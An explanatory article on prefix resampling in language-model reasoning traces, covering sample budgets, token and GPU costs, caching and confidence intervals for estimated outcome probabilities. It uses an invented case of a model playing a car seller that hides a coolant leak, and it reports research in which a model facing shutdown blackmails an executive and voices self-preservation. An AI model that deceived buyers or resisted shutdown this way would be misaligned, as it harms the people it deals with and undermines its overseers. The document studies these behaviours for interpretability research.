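# Sample budgets, estimator variance and granularity in prefix resampling studies

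## What a prefix resampling study measures

Prefix resampling is a method for finding where in a language model's written reasoning a particular ending became likely. A researcher cuts off a piece of the model's existing reasoning partway through, gives the cut text back to the model and lets it continue. After doing this dozens of times from the same cut, the researcher counts how many of the new endings have some property of interest, such as a correct answer or a lie to a customer. Plotting the counts from many cuts gives a curve showing how the chance of that ending rose and fell over the course of the reasoning.

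Prefix resampling depends on the randomness in a language model's output. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the sampling software draws one at random, favouring the likelier ones. The drawn token becomes part of the text that determines the next set of probabilities. A half-finished piece of reasoning can therefore end in many ways, and a single draw can decide between them. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model that writes "2021" as the current year goes on to name Queen Elizabeth as British head of state, while one that writes "2024" names King Charles. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a single reasoning trace is inadequate evidence about what causes a model's decisions,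 because it is only one draw from the distribution of traces the model defines.

### Terms and symbols

The *base trace* is the recorded reasoning under study. A study may count its length, T, in tokens, sentences or, for a model that uses tools, agent steps. A *prefix* is the part of the base trace from its start up to a cutting point k. If the trace is cut by sentences, prefix 30 is the first thirty sentences. A study samples from m prefixes. The *spacing*, s, is the distance between neighbouring prefixes, and when the spacing is even, m is roughly T/s. A *continuation* (many papers say "rollout") is the new text the model writes after a prefix, and the *sample count*, n, is the number of continuations per prefix.

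The thing to measure is the *outcome probability*, p_k, the chance that a continuation from prefix k ends in the outcome under study. Written out, it is a sum over every text c that the model could produce from there:

p_k = Σ_c P(c | prompt, prefix k) × [1 if c ends in the outcome, 0 if not]

There are too many possible texts to compute that sum, so researchers estimate it from a sample. If x_k of the n sampled continuations end in the outcome, the estimate is p̂_k = x_k / n. The *shift*, Δ_k, is p_k minus the outcome probability at the previous sampled prefix.

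All of this holds for one model with one prompt, one set of sampling settings and one rule for scoring the endings, and changing any of these changes p_k.

The quantity has no settled name. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "potential" and notes that it resembles the value function in reinforcement learning, which gives the expected reward from a given state. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls it "success probability". The outcome can also have more than two possible values. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) tracks a separate probability for each answer the model might give, which can show, for instance, the answer 12 losing its lead to the answer 18 partway through a trace. With two outcomes, a single p_k is enough because the other probability is 1 − p_k.

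### A car sale in sixty sentences

In an invented example, a model plays the seller of a used car with a slow coolant leak, which the seller knows about and the buyer does not. The buyer asks whether the engine ever runs hot. The model reasons for 60 sentences (T = 60, or about 1,200 tokens) and then sends a reply that hides the leak. A researcher cuts the reasoning trace every ten sentences (s = 10, m = 5), draws 50 continuations from each prefix, and counts the replies that hide the leak.

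| Prefix k | Where the reasoning stands | Replies hiding the leak, of 50 | Estimate of p_k | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | restates the question and the car's faults | 15 | 0.30 | |
| 20 | compares the asking price with the repair bill | 16 | 0.32 | +0.02 |
| 30 | notes that the buyer may order an inspection | 14 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| 40 | plans to talk about the recent service | 41 | 0.82 | +0.54 |
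| 50 | drafts the reply | 48 | 0.96 | +0.14 |

Up to sentence 30, honesty was the likelier ending. The base trace ended in concealment, but about seven in ten of the continuations from its early prefixes disclosed the leak. Then, somewhere between sentences 31 and 40, the odds turned over. The five estimates cannot place the turn more exactly than that. Nor can they rule out that the probability climbed, fell back and climbed again between the two cuts. (The small wobbles among the first three values are what one would expect from 50 random draws even if p_k never moved.)

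p_k describes the endings that can follow a prefix, not whether sentence k is itself honest, so the estimates are not deception scores for individual sentences. Suppose sentence 17 of the trace reads "I could simply deny that there is a leak." This is the most damning line in the first half, but the probability hardly changes around it, because the model goes on to weigh other options with or without it. Suppose sentence 34 is the true statement "The buyer asked about the temperature gauge, and the gauge has been fine." If finer sampling put most of the jump at that sentence, it would still be the one that mattered, since it leads towards an evasive answer. The outright lie in the draft at sentence 55 can raise the probability by at most about 0.04, because concealment was already close to certain before the model wrote it. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026), whose used-car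 setting is the pattern for this example, likewise defines a sentence's importance by its effect on the endings rather than its content.

Published traces show the same pattern. In a study of how a model screens résumés, Macar and colleagues note that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" occurs with a refusal 99% of the time but has a minuscule causal effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. Ko and colleagues show a competition mathematics trace in which the chance of a correct answer falls from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, though neither token is the arithmetic error. The chance recovers to 0.80 after the model writes "But wait" and starts correcting its arithmetic.

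### What a shift compares

A shift compares the text in the base trace with the text the model would usually have written at that point. p_30 already averages over everything the model might write after sentence 30, so the average of p_40 over all possible next ten sentences must equal p_30. If a quarter of the possible passages lead to 0.82, as the recorded one did, and the rest lead to 0.10, the average is 0.25 × 0.82 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.28, which is p_30. The jump of +0.54 therefore means that the model happened to write an unusually bad passage, and that the more likely passages from the same point led towards disclosure. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) proves the general result that the outcome probability has no expected drift under a fixed way of continuing.

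When a researcher picks base traces by how they ended, a rising average curve is partly a product of that selection. Bachmann and colleagues prove that among traces that end correctly, the average chance of a correct ending never falls from one token to the next. The same reasoning applies to traces picked because they end in a lie. Individual traces can still fall along the way. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, only 15% to 45% of the correct traces rose steadily, depending on the model.

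A flat stretch shows only that the model reliably produces something equivalent whenever it starts from there, so the steps in it aren't necessarily padding. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication that a model always gets right and cannot do without. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a strong model evaluating a Boolean expression reaches the right answer when it resumes from any step. No step shifts the outcome probability, even though the steps may be necessary to the result.

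### Forced answers

A similar measurement uses fewer tokens. The researcher stops the model at prefix k, closes its reasoning and makes it answer at once instead of letting it continue. Zhou and colleagues do this with a branch of at most 48 tokens, while a full continuation in the same experiments can run to thousands. They call the chance that the forced answer is correct the "commitment" and the chance that the eventual answer is correct the "verdict", which is p_k with correctness as the outcome.

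The forced-answer rate and p_30 can differ widely. Suppose the car seller, forced to reply right after sentence 30, hides the leak in 30 of 50 tries, giving a forced-answer rate of 0.60, while p_30 is 0.28. Both numbers are right, because an immediate reply would tend to be evasive and further reasoning usually leads to disclosure. Zhou and colleagues derive an identity by which the gap of 0.32 is the total change expected from further reasoning.

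They also showed by experiment that the two measures can differ. At 90 points where a small reasoning model held the correct answer to a mathematics problem, they inserted a sentence announcing an error and asserting a wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were correct in only 32.2% of cases, but continuations from the same points ended correctly in 93.6% of cases, against 94.4% without the insertion. A study that used only forced answers would have greatly overstated the insertion's effect on the final answer. Forced answers can also miss a real effect. In a trace examined in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), the model's decision to try a different calculation sharply raises the chance of a correct ending, but forced answers do not register this because the model has not yet done the calculation.

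Which one to use depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to stop a model early needs both. Only continuations can show when an ending became likely, but they use more of the sample budget.

### Deleted and rewritten sentences

The other closely related method is to edit the trace. A researcher deletes sentence k, keeps everything after it and checks whether the answer changes, which it often does not. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that interventions on single steps were uninformative for this reason, and attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from the remaining steps. In the car sale, deleting sentence 34 while keeping sentences 35 to 60 would leave the drafted lie in place, and the reply would be the same. Editing therefore tests the finished text, while resampling discards the later text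 and measures how the model would continue without it.

Replacing a sentence with one the researcher wrote raises a different problem, because the model might never have written such a sentence. Macar and colleagues tested this in a scenario where a model facing shutdown can blackmail an executive. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the model's reasoning. The effects clustered near zero when these sentences were handwritten or taken from other traces. The effects were much larger when they instead resampled at that position until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, and for some meanings blackmail disappeared entirely. The handwritten edits seem to have mostly measured how the model reacts to out-of-place text.

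Resampling can also understate a sentence's importance, because a model that loses an idea at sentence k may have it again at sentence k + 3. Many continuations from just before the sentence then reach the same idea a little later, so the shift is small even though the idea is decisive. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many times they must resample before an idea stays away. In the blackmail scenario, statements of self-preservation stayed away after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed the outcome, while plans mattered more. A large shift is therefore fairly direct evidence that the text at that point made a difference, but a small one can have more than one explanation.

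### Who uses the method

Bogdan and colleagues use prefix resampling to locate decisive steps in mathematical reasoning, which are mostly sentences that set a plan or turn back from one. Ko and colleagues use it to look for single tokens that trigger failures in mathematics. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, fresh attempts from just before such a token succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 23% from just after it. Merrill and Srivastava use the method to find where deception becomes likely. It is also widely used in training. Zhou and colleagues point out that developers of process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a solution, often use the share of correct continuations as the training label.

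### The three choices behind a budget

What all these studies spend is continuations, and three decisions settle how much.

A prefix resampling study has to choose which prefixes to sample from. The car sale example used five prefixes with 50 continuations each, for a total of 250. Cutting after every sentence would have taken 3,000 continuations. Ko and colleagues cut after every token.

Studies differ widely in how many continuations they sample from each prefix. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) starts with 4, Merrill and Srivastava draw 50, Ko and colleagues 64, and Bachmann and colleagues 128.

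The researcher must also choose how long each continuation may run before it is cut off and scored as it stands. This *token cap* changes what p_k means, because an ending that does not fit under the cap cannot count. Bulut allowed 1,024 tokens of further reasoning and found apparent breakthroughs midway through the traces of one small model. With 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from prefixes only 16 tokens long. The apparent breakthroughs were the points at which the rest of the solution began to fit under the smaller cap. A cap of 300 tokens, or about fifteen sentences, would distort the car sale results in the same way. If continuations ran about as long as the base trace did, hardly any from the first four prefixes would reach a reply. A researcher who scored the unfinished ones as "did not hide the leak" would see a curve near zero up to sentence 40 and a jump to 0.96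 at sentence 50, ten sentences after the real turn.

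## What a study costs in tokens and machine time

Drawing n continuations from each of m prefixes gives m × n continuations, or 250 in the car sale. That count is a poor measure of compute because continuations differ in length. One that starts after sentence 10 runs for about fifty sentences, compared with about ten for one that starts after sentence 50. Generating text uses most of the compute, so it makes more sense to budget in generated tokens.

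### The cost formulas

Suppose that a continuation runs, on average, about as long as what remains of the base trace. If k is the cutting point in tokens, that length is T − k, and adding up over the m cutting points gives

generated tokens ≈ n × Σ (T − k)

When the cuts spread evenly over the trace, the average remainder is T/2, so

generated tokens ≈ n × m × T / 2

If the cuts lie s tokens apart, there are T/s of them, and

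generated tokens ≈ n × T² / (2s)

Ko and colleagues derive the last formula for a cut after every token (s = 1), and Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues find the same rate of growth for wider spacings. In the car sale example, the trace has 1,200 tokens, and the five cuts have 1,000, 800, 600, 400 and 200 tokens after them, or 3,000 in all. With 50 continuations from each cut, the model writes 150,000 tokens, which equals 50 × 5 × 1,200 / 2.

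Doubling the length of a trace doubles the number of tokens a study needs if the number of prefixes is fixed, because each continuation is twice as long. If the spacing between prefixes is fixed instead, the study needs four times as many tokens, because there are also twice as many prefixes. The table shows both cases for 100 continuations per prefix.

| Where the researcher cuts | Prefixes at T = 8,000 | Continuations at T = 8,000 | Generated tokens at T = 8,000 | Generated tokens at T = 16,000 |
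|---|---|---|---|---|
| after every token | 8,000 | 800,000 | 3.2 billion | 12.8 billion |
| after every sentence of 20 tokens | 400 | 40,000 | 160 million | 640 million |
| at 25 evenly spread points | 25 | 2,500 | 10 million | 20 million |

For the 8,000-token trace, the most compute-intensive design uses 320 times as much compute as the least intensive, entirely because it has more prefixes. Coarser units and searches that skip most prefixes therefore save a lot of compute. The sample count matters less in practice, at least partly because researchers rarely vary it by more than a factor of about ten.

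Resampling from the early part of a trace also takes far more tokens than resampling from the late part. If the prefixes are evenly spaced, those in the first half account for three quarters of the generated tokens, and those in the last quarter for a sixteenth. A researcher who has reason to think that the outcome stayed open until halfway can therefore resample the whole second half with a quarter of the tokens needed for the full trace.

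### Continuations that outrun the base trace

The formulas rest on the assumption that continuations are about as long as the text they replace. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, measured this for two Qwen3 reasoning models, drawing eight continuations per prefix. They ran the 32-billion-parameter model on 100 mathematics problems from MATH-500 and the 8-billion-parameter model on 50 hard science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

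| Share of the trace in the prefix | MATH-500: mean continuation ÷ remaining trace | GPQA-Diamond: mean continuation ÷ remaining trace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| 30% | 1.05 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 1.16 | 1.45 |

The continuations from these three prefixes used, in total, about 8% more tokens than the formula predicts on the mathematics problems and 21% more on the science questions. The error grows towards the end of the trace, but it matters least there because late continuations are short. The real excess on GPQA-Diamond may be larger, because Wang and Zhu cut off any continuation that reached twice the remaining length. The assumption still seems good enough for planning with ordinary reasoning traces.

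This assumption can fail badly when the base trace is unusually long or short. If the car seller typically reasons for 2,400 tokens but the researcher recorded a trace of 1,200, continuations from the first few sentences will run to about 2,400 tokens, and that part of the study will use twice the tokens budgeted. If the base trace kept repeating its reasoning before it stopped, the budget will be too high. Picking the longest or shortest trace from a batch makes this error more likely. A pilot of ten continuations at each of three or four points uses few tokens and replaces the assumption with a measured average.

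Capping each continuation at L tokens changes the total to roughly n × L × (T − L/2) / s, which grows in proportion to T rather than T². In the every-sentence design above, a cap of 1,000 tokens would reduce the total from 160 million tokens to 37.5 million. But most of the continuations would then stop before reaching an answer, so the study would no longer measure the same quantity.

### Reading the prefix

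A count of generated tokens leaves out the tokens the model has to process as input. Before it can continue from a prefix, it must process the prompt and the whole prefix. If it repeats this for each continuation, a study with evenly spread cuts processes about n × m × T / 2 prefix tokens, as many as it generates, plus the prompt tokens for every continuation.

Reading uses the same arithmetic as writing. Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, a paper on training models from partly completed solutions, charges two floating-point operations per model parameter for every token processed during sampling, and counts the tokens of supplied prefixes because "prefixing is not free". In that training method they stayed under about 15% of all tokens, since Beliaev capped the prefixes and shortened them to nothing by the end. A resampling study that re-reads everything would spend about half its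 arithmetic on reading. (It would not spend half its time that way. A processor can read all the tokens of a prefix at once but has to write new ones in order, so a token read is much quicker than a token written.)

Almost all of this reading is avoidable. A transformer, the standard design for language models, computes numbers called keys and values for each token at each layer and uses them to process later tokens. They depend only on that token and the ones before it, so all continuations of a prefix need the same keys and values for that prefix. A server can compute them once and store them in a key-value cache. Prefix resampling suits caching unusually well because every prefix is the beginning of the same base trace. In the design with 25 prefixes and 100 continuations each, rereading the prefix for every continuation requires processing about 10 million tokens. Reading each prefix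 once reduces this to about 100,000, and reading the whole trace once and caching all its keys and values reduces it to 8,000.

Wang, Yu and colleagues rely on the same property in *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning*. Their method keeps many partial solutions running and repeatedly drops some and copies others. When it copies a partial solution, it reorders the stored keys and values to match, so it never recomputes the shared text.

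The cache matters more when the continuation is short. A forced answer may be only a few dozen tokens long, so without a cache nearly all the computation would go into reading the prefix. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), which uses very short probes to decide where a training method should branch, counts one mathematics probe as 10 tokens of processing when it can reuse the stored prefix. All the probes together then add at most 6% to the computation used to generate the traces.

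The cache only works for text that matches token for token from the beginning, so if a researcher inserts a sentence at position 10, the model has to process everything after that position again. Stored keys and values also take up memory that a busy server needs for other requests, so if a study sends its requests in random order over several hours, the server may discard a prefix before the next continuation needs it. Sending all n requests for one prefix together avoids most of this problem.

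### Attention, memory and batching

Even with a perfect cache, generating a token takes more computation late in a long text than early in a short one, because attention reads the stored keys and values of every earlier token. Over a study with evenly spread cuts, these reads total about n × m × T² / 3. If the spacing between cuts is fixed, this total grows with the cube of the trace length, so doubling the trace multiplies it by eight.

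The cubic term adds little for short traces. In a typical model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, attention takes as much arithmetic as everything else combined at a context of about 30,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, it adds roughly a quarter to the compute for each new token. Reasoning traces from small models mostly stay below that range, but agent traces can be much longer, and for those the simple token formula understates the compute needed to sample at a fixed spacing.

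Memory is often the tighter constraint. Llama-3.1-8B needs about 128 kilobytes per token for its keys and values at the usual 16-bit precision, or about a gigabyte for 8,000 tokens. A hundred continuations can share the stored prefix, but each needs room for its own new text. If they start from a cut near the beginning and run to 8,000 tokens, they need nearly 100 gigabytes by the time they finish, which is more than an 80-gigabyte A100 graphics processor can hold alongside the model. They need only about 14 gigabytes if the cut is at token 7,000.

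Processors generate text efficiently only in batches. To generate one token, the processor has to fetch all the model's parameters from memory, and it can use the same fetch to generate the next token of a hundred other continuations. The continuations in a study are independent of one another, so a researcher can run as many at once as memory allows. Choosing the next prefix based on earlier results loses some of this efficiency, because each round has to wait for the one before.

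Methods that do the same amount of sampling can take very different amounts of time. Wang and colleagues compared their parallel sampler with a sequential one on MATH-500, giving both a budget of 128 times a single attempt. The slowest 5% of problems took at least 1,318 seconds with the sequential method and at least 73.7 seconds with the parallel one. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a comparison of ways to spend extra computation on a question, measures cost in generated tokens because elapsed time depends on the hardware, batch size and degree of parallelism, which aren't part of the method itself. The same convention makes sense for resampling studies, provided they also report the hardware and total machine time, since a token count doesn't show whether a study would take a day or a month.

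### Paying by the token

Researchers who use a commercial service pay per token and leave memory and batching to the provider. Providers usually charge most for output, less for fresh input and least for cached input. At hypothetical prices of $2 per million tokens for output, $0.50 for fresh input and $0.05 for cached input, the 25-prefix study of an 8,000-token trace would cost $20 for output, plus $5 for input without caching or $0.50 with it, so caching would reduce the total by 18%. If the researcher instead forced an immediate 48-token answer at each point, output would cost only $0.24, and caching would reduce the total from $5.24 to $0.74.

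In the invented case, a model on a private machine processes the 8,000-token trace once for all 2,500 continuations. A hosted provider that bills each request separately charges for 10 million tokens of cached input, even if its server also processed the trace only once.

Scoring the continuations adds to the cost. Bigelow and colleagues (2024) paid about $2 per million tokens for GPT-3.5, the model under study, and about $0.075 per million for a second model that extracted the final answer from each continuation. A judge that reads every continuation in full processes as many tokens as the first model wrote. At a twenty-seventh of the main model's price, the judge adds little to the bill, but one as expensive as the model under study could add substantially. Merrill and Srivastava avoided this expense by building scenarios in which a program can determine from the hidden facts whether a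 reply was deceptive. For agent traces, running the tools and restoring the environment add costs that token counts don't include.

### What published studies have spent

Four studies report enough detail to calculate the tokens or machine time used per trace. They use different units and models, so the last column is only a rough comparison.

| Study | Base traces | Sampling | Reported total | Average per trace |
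|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigelow and colleagues, 2024 | about 30 for each of 7 tasks | every token; 30 per likely next token | about $500 | about 1 million tokens, or $2 |
| Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast* | 200 | every token or every sentence; 200 per likely next token | 1.77 billion tokens | 8.9 million tokens |
| Merrill and Srivastava, 2026 | 100,000 | 14 to 15 selected sentences; 50 each | 94.1 million continuations, 91.5 billion tokens | 915,000 tokens |
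| Ko and colleagues, 2026 | 1,610 | every token; 64 each | 4,047 GPU-hours | 2.5 GPU-hours |

The 2024 study's token count looks low because its traces were short. By the formula, drawing 30 continuations after every token takes a million tokens for a trace of only about 260 tokens. The real traces must have been even shorter on average, because the method branches before it samples. At each position it takes every next token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and draws 30 continuations from each. If two tokens qualify at a position, n is effectively 60.

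*Forking Fast* uses the same branching with 200 continuations per branch, on 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it cuts after every token and caps continuations at 400 tokens. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which writes much longer traces, it cuts only after every sentence and caps continuations at 1,536 tokens. The study collected this many samples as a reference for testing designs that need less compute, so it used far more compute than its authors would recommend for routine use.

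Ko and colleagues report their machine time by benchmark. All their runs used eight A100 processors at a time and together amount to about three weeks of continuous running.

| Benchmark | Traces | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per trace | Cap on continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM1K (grade-school problems) | 700 | 392 | 0.56 | 1,024 tokens |
| MATH500 | 700 | 2,087 | 3.0 | 2,048 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 210 | 1,568 | 7.5 | 4,096 tokens |

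An AIME trace took about thirteen times as much GPU time as a grade-school one. Ko and colleagues attribute the difference to trace length and its quadratic effect, but the measurements fit that explanation only loosely. If trace lengths had doubled from one benchmark to the next, as the caps did, GPU time should have risen by a factor of about four at each step. The factors were 5.3 and 2.5. One likely reason for the smaller second factor is that Ko and colleagues stopped sampling a trace once the success rate had stayed at zero for 20 tokens in a row. Their weaker models hardly ever succeed on AIME problems, so sampling probably ended early on many of those traces, which lowered the average. A hard problem that a model can sometimes solve may well take much more than 7.5 GPU-hours.

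The 4,047 hours also cover only the main analysis. For a later training experiment, the same authors searched for harmful tokens in three models' traces on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, which are similar to those in GSM1K. At the GSM1K rate of 0.56 hours per trace, this search would add roughly 12,500 GPU-hours, though two of the three models were very small and probably ran faster.

Merrill and Srivastava's study is by far the largest in total, but its use of tokens and machine time per trace is moderate because they sampled at only 14 or 15 sentences. They ran 24 GPUs (8 RTX A6000 and 16 L40s) for about six weeks, or about 24,000 GPU-hours. This works out to about a quarter of a GPU-hour per trace and 3.8 million tokens per GPU-hour. At the same rate, the three designs for an 8,000-token trace would take about 2.6, 42 and 850 GPU-hours. Those figures are probably too low, since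 the traces in this study were much shorter than 8,000 tokens and longer contexts slow generation.

Two features of Merrill and Srivastava's totals are unexplained. The 1.46 million prefixes, at 50 continuations each, account for only 73 million of the 94.1 million continuations. The rest may come from the preliminary stage, in which they sampled each scenario repeatedly until they had one honest and one deceptive trace. The continuations also seem too long, averaging about 970 tokens or 56 sentences. Whole base traces averaged 43 to 70 sentences, depending on the model, so continuations from cuts in the middle should have been about half as long as that. Either the continuations made the traces much longer than the originals, or the totals include the prefix again with each continuation. If they include the prefix, the true rate of generation would be nearer 2 million tokens per GPU-hour,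 and the estimates above would roughly double.

### Reusing samples

Once a large set of continuations exists, other researchers can use it to answer new questions with almost no extra compute. They can drop prefixes from a dense set to see what a coarser spacing would have found, or draw subsets of the continuations to see what a smaller n would have found. *Sample More, Reflect Less* uses the second method in a different setting. It generated 16 solutions per question once, then drew 200 subsets at each of eight sizes from 1 to 16 to plot accuracy against compute. Generating a fresh batch for each size would have taken 52 solutions per question for a single draw at each size.

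The possible uses of a released dataset depend on how much of the generated data it includes. Ko and colleagues published their base traces for all seven models, with the success rate at every token estimated from 64 continuations. Anyone can apply a different threshold to those curves or test a new smoothing method on them, but checking the continuations for signs of self-doubt would require their text. Merrill and Srivastava's corpus, at about 2.2 terabytes, includes both the traces and the continuations. A researcher could rescore them for another outcome, such as whether the car seller offers an inspection, without generating any new tokens.

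Neither set can replace samples from a different model, and the largest model in either has 20 billion parameters. Reusing a set also means accepting its cut points. Merrill and Srivastava concentrated their cuts around the sharpest rise in deception, so their corpus contains little information about what happens elsewhere.

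## How precise an estimate from a given number of samples is

Drawing 50 continuations from a prefix instead of 100 halves the number of tokens generated for that prefix but makes the estimate noisier. For a single prefix, a short formula gives the size of the noise. It covers only the error in p_k for the one recorded trace, not how much other traces from the same prompt might differ.

### The standard error

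Score each continuation 1 if it ends in the outcome and 0 if it does not, and write p for p_k. The average score is p. A score lies 1 − p away from that average with probability p, and p away from it with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The model draws each continuation independently of the others, so the variances add up, and the number of continuations that end in the outcome has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get the estimate p̂ divides the variance by n²:

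variance of p̂ = p(1 − p) / n

standard error of p̂ = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. In about 95% of studies, the estimate lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. Researchers usually report this 95% half-width on either side of the estimate. In the car sale, 14 of the 50 continuations from sentence 30 hid the leak, so the estimate is 0.28. Using 0.28 in place of the unknown p gives a standard error of 0.063 and a range from 0.16 to 0.40.

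| Continuations from one prefix | Half-width at p = 0.5 | Half-width at p = 0.1 or 0.9 | Study with this sample count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.19 | |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.08 | Merrill and Srivastava |
| 64 | 0.12 | 0.07 | Ko and colleagues |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Macar and colleagues |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.03 | |

The formula does not include trace length, so a prefix of a 50,000-token agent trace needs no more continuations than a prefix of a 500-token one, although each continuation will probably use far more tokens.

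Turning the formula round gives the sample count for a target half-width w:

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / w²

Since p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, a sample size planned for p = 0.5 is large enough for any p. It is also not very wasteful over most of the range, because a prefix with p = 0.3 still needs 84% as many continuations, although one with p = 0.1 or 0.9 needs only 36%. The last column of the next table applies the counts to the design with 25 evenly spread prefixes on an 8,000-token trace.

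| Target half-width | Continuations per prefix at p = 0.5 | Generated tokens for the 25-prefix study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 24 | 2.4 million |
| 0.10 | 96 | 9.6 million |
| 0.05 | 384 | 38 million |
| 0.02 | 2,401 | 240 million |

Halving the error takes four times as many tokens. Published studies mostly use between about 16 and 200 continuations per prefix, probably because fewer give very rough estimates and the number of tokens needed for further precision grows quickly above that range.

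### Intervals for small samples and extreme rates

The "plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" recipe relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws follows a bell curve. It also uses the estimate in place of the unknown p. Both approximations fail when n is small or when nearly all the continuations end the same way. In the car sale, 48 of the 50 continuations from sentence 50 hid the leak, and the recipe gives a range from 0.906 to 1.014, which includes probabilities above 1. If all 50 had hidden it, the estimated standard error would have been zero, as if the researcher knew p exactly.

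There are three common replacements. The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but works out the standard error separately for each candidate value of p, and retains the candidates that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors of the estimate. With z = 1.96, its ends are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. It contains every p for which the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one and the chance of a count at least as low are both 2.5% or more. For 3 of 4, the upper end is 0.994, the p at which the chance of three or fewer, 1 − p⁴, equals 0.025. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, usually one that treats all values of p as equally likely, and updates it with the data. If the outcome occurs in x of n continuations, that prior gives a Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x) distribution,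 and the interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point.

| Method | 3 of 4 | 48 of 50 | 0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.33 to 1.17 | 0.906 to 1.014 | 0 to 0 |
| Wilson | 0.30 to 0.95 | 0.865 to 0.989 | 0 to 0.037 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.19 to 0.99 | 0.863 to 0.995 | 0 to 0.036 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.28 to 0.95 | 0.865 to 0.988 | 0.0003 to 0.036 |

Three successes in four tries are compatible with a p anywhere from about a third to nearly one. Four continuations per prefix, the number Bulut starts with, can therefore show that an ending is possible but give only a rough idea of how likely it is.

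Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1 and generated 200 datasets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At n = 100, the nominal 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and at smaller sizes it did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed data, also contained the true rate less often than they should. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal rates even for small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one and advise against Clopper-Pearson, which is wider than necessary.

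The paper is about benchmarks with few questions, but the same arithmetic applies to continuations from one prefix. If anything, it fits continuations better, because they don't come in related groups as benchmark questions often do.

The 92.5% is an average over all true rates. Results are much worse near 0 and 1, where many of the prefixes in resampling studies fall. If the car seller's true p at some late sentence is 0.98, there is a 36% chance that all 50 continuations hide the leak. The normal interval then shrinks to the single value 1.00 and misses the true value. At this p, the normal interval contains the true value only 64% of the time. The Wilson interval contains it 92% of the time, which is a little under 95% but usable.

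### When no continuation shows the outcome

Safety researchers often study rare outcomes, so counts of zero come up a lot. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no case in n continuations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided upper bound:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 0 of 100, the bound is 2.95%. (The intervals in the table end slightly higher because they are two-sided, leaving 2.5% on each side rather than 5% on one.) *REIN* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain when their answers would be unreliable, uses the same bound for prompts that a model never answers correctly, with upper limits of 31%, 17%, 9% and 4.6% for zero successes in 8, 16, 32 and 64 attempts. So if none of 16 continuations from a prefix contains a lie, the prefix may still lead to a lie about one time in six.

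Showing that an outcome is rare takes many samples for the same reason. A researcher who wants 95% confidence that the car seller lies in fewer than 1% of continuations from a prefix needs to sample 299 continuations and find no lies. Lowering the limit to 0.1% raises the number to nearly 3,000.

### Whether the noise follows the formula

The formula assumes independent draws with the same p. The sampling software should guarantee this, but a program could reuse a random seed and produce duplicates, or a hosted provider could change the model halfway through a study. Bigelow and colleagues checked the assumption for *Forking Fast*.

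They took two multiple-choice questions with 1,000 samples per branch at every token and split the samples into separate groups of equal size. At each position they measured the total variation distance between the groups' answer distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the answer shares. With only two possible outcomes, this is the absolute difference between the two estimates of p. If the error shrinks with the square root of the sample count, a plot of log distance against log sample count should be a straight line with a slope of −0.5. The fitted slope up to 200 samples was −0.49. The measured distances were between 0.98 and 1.01 times the distance they computed for independent draws.

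The 100-question datasets fit the formula somewhat less closely. The main text gives slopes of −0.476 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and −0.484 for the distilled reasoning model, while the appendix gives −0.477 and −0.458, and the paper does not explain the difference. A slope of −0.458 would mean that error falls slightly more slowly than the formula predicts, but the gap is only about 10% over a tenfold increase in samples. A second check compared separate runs, in case conditions had changed between them. At 200 samples, the distance was 0.0451 between runs and 0.0442 within a run.

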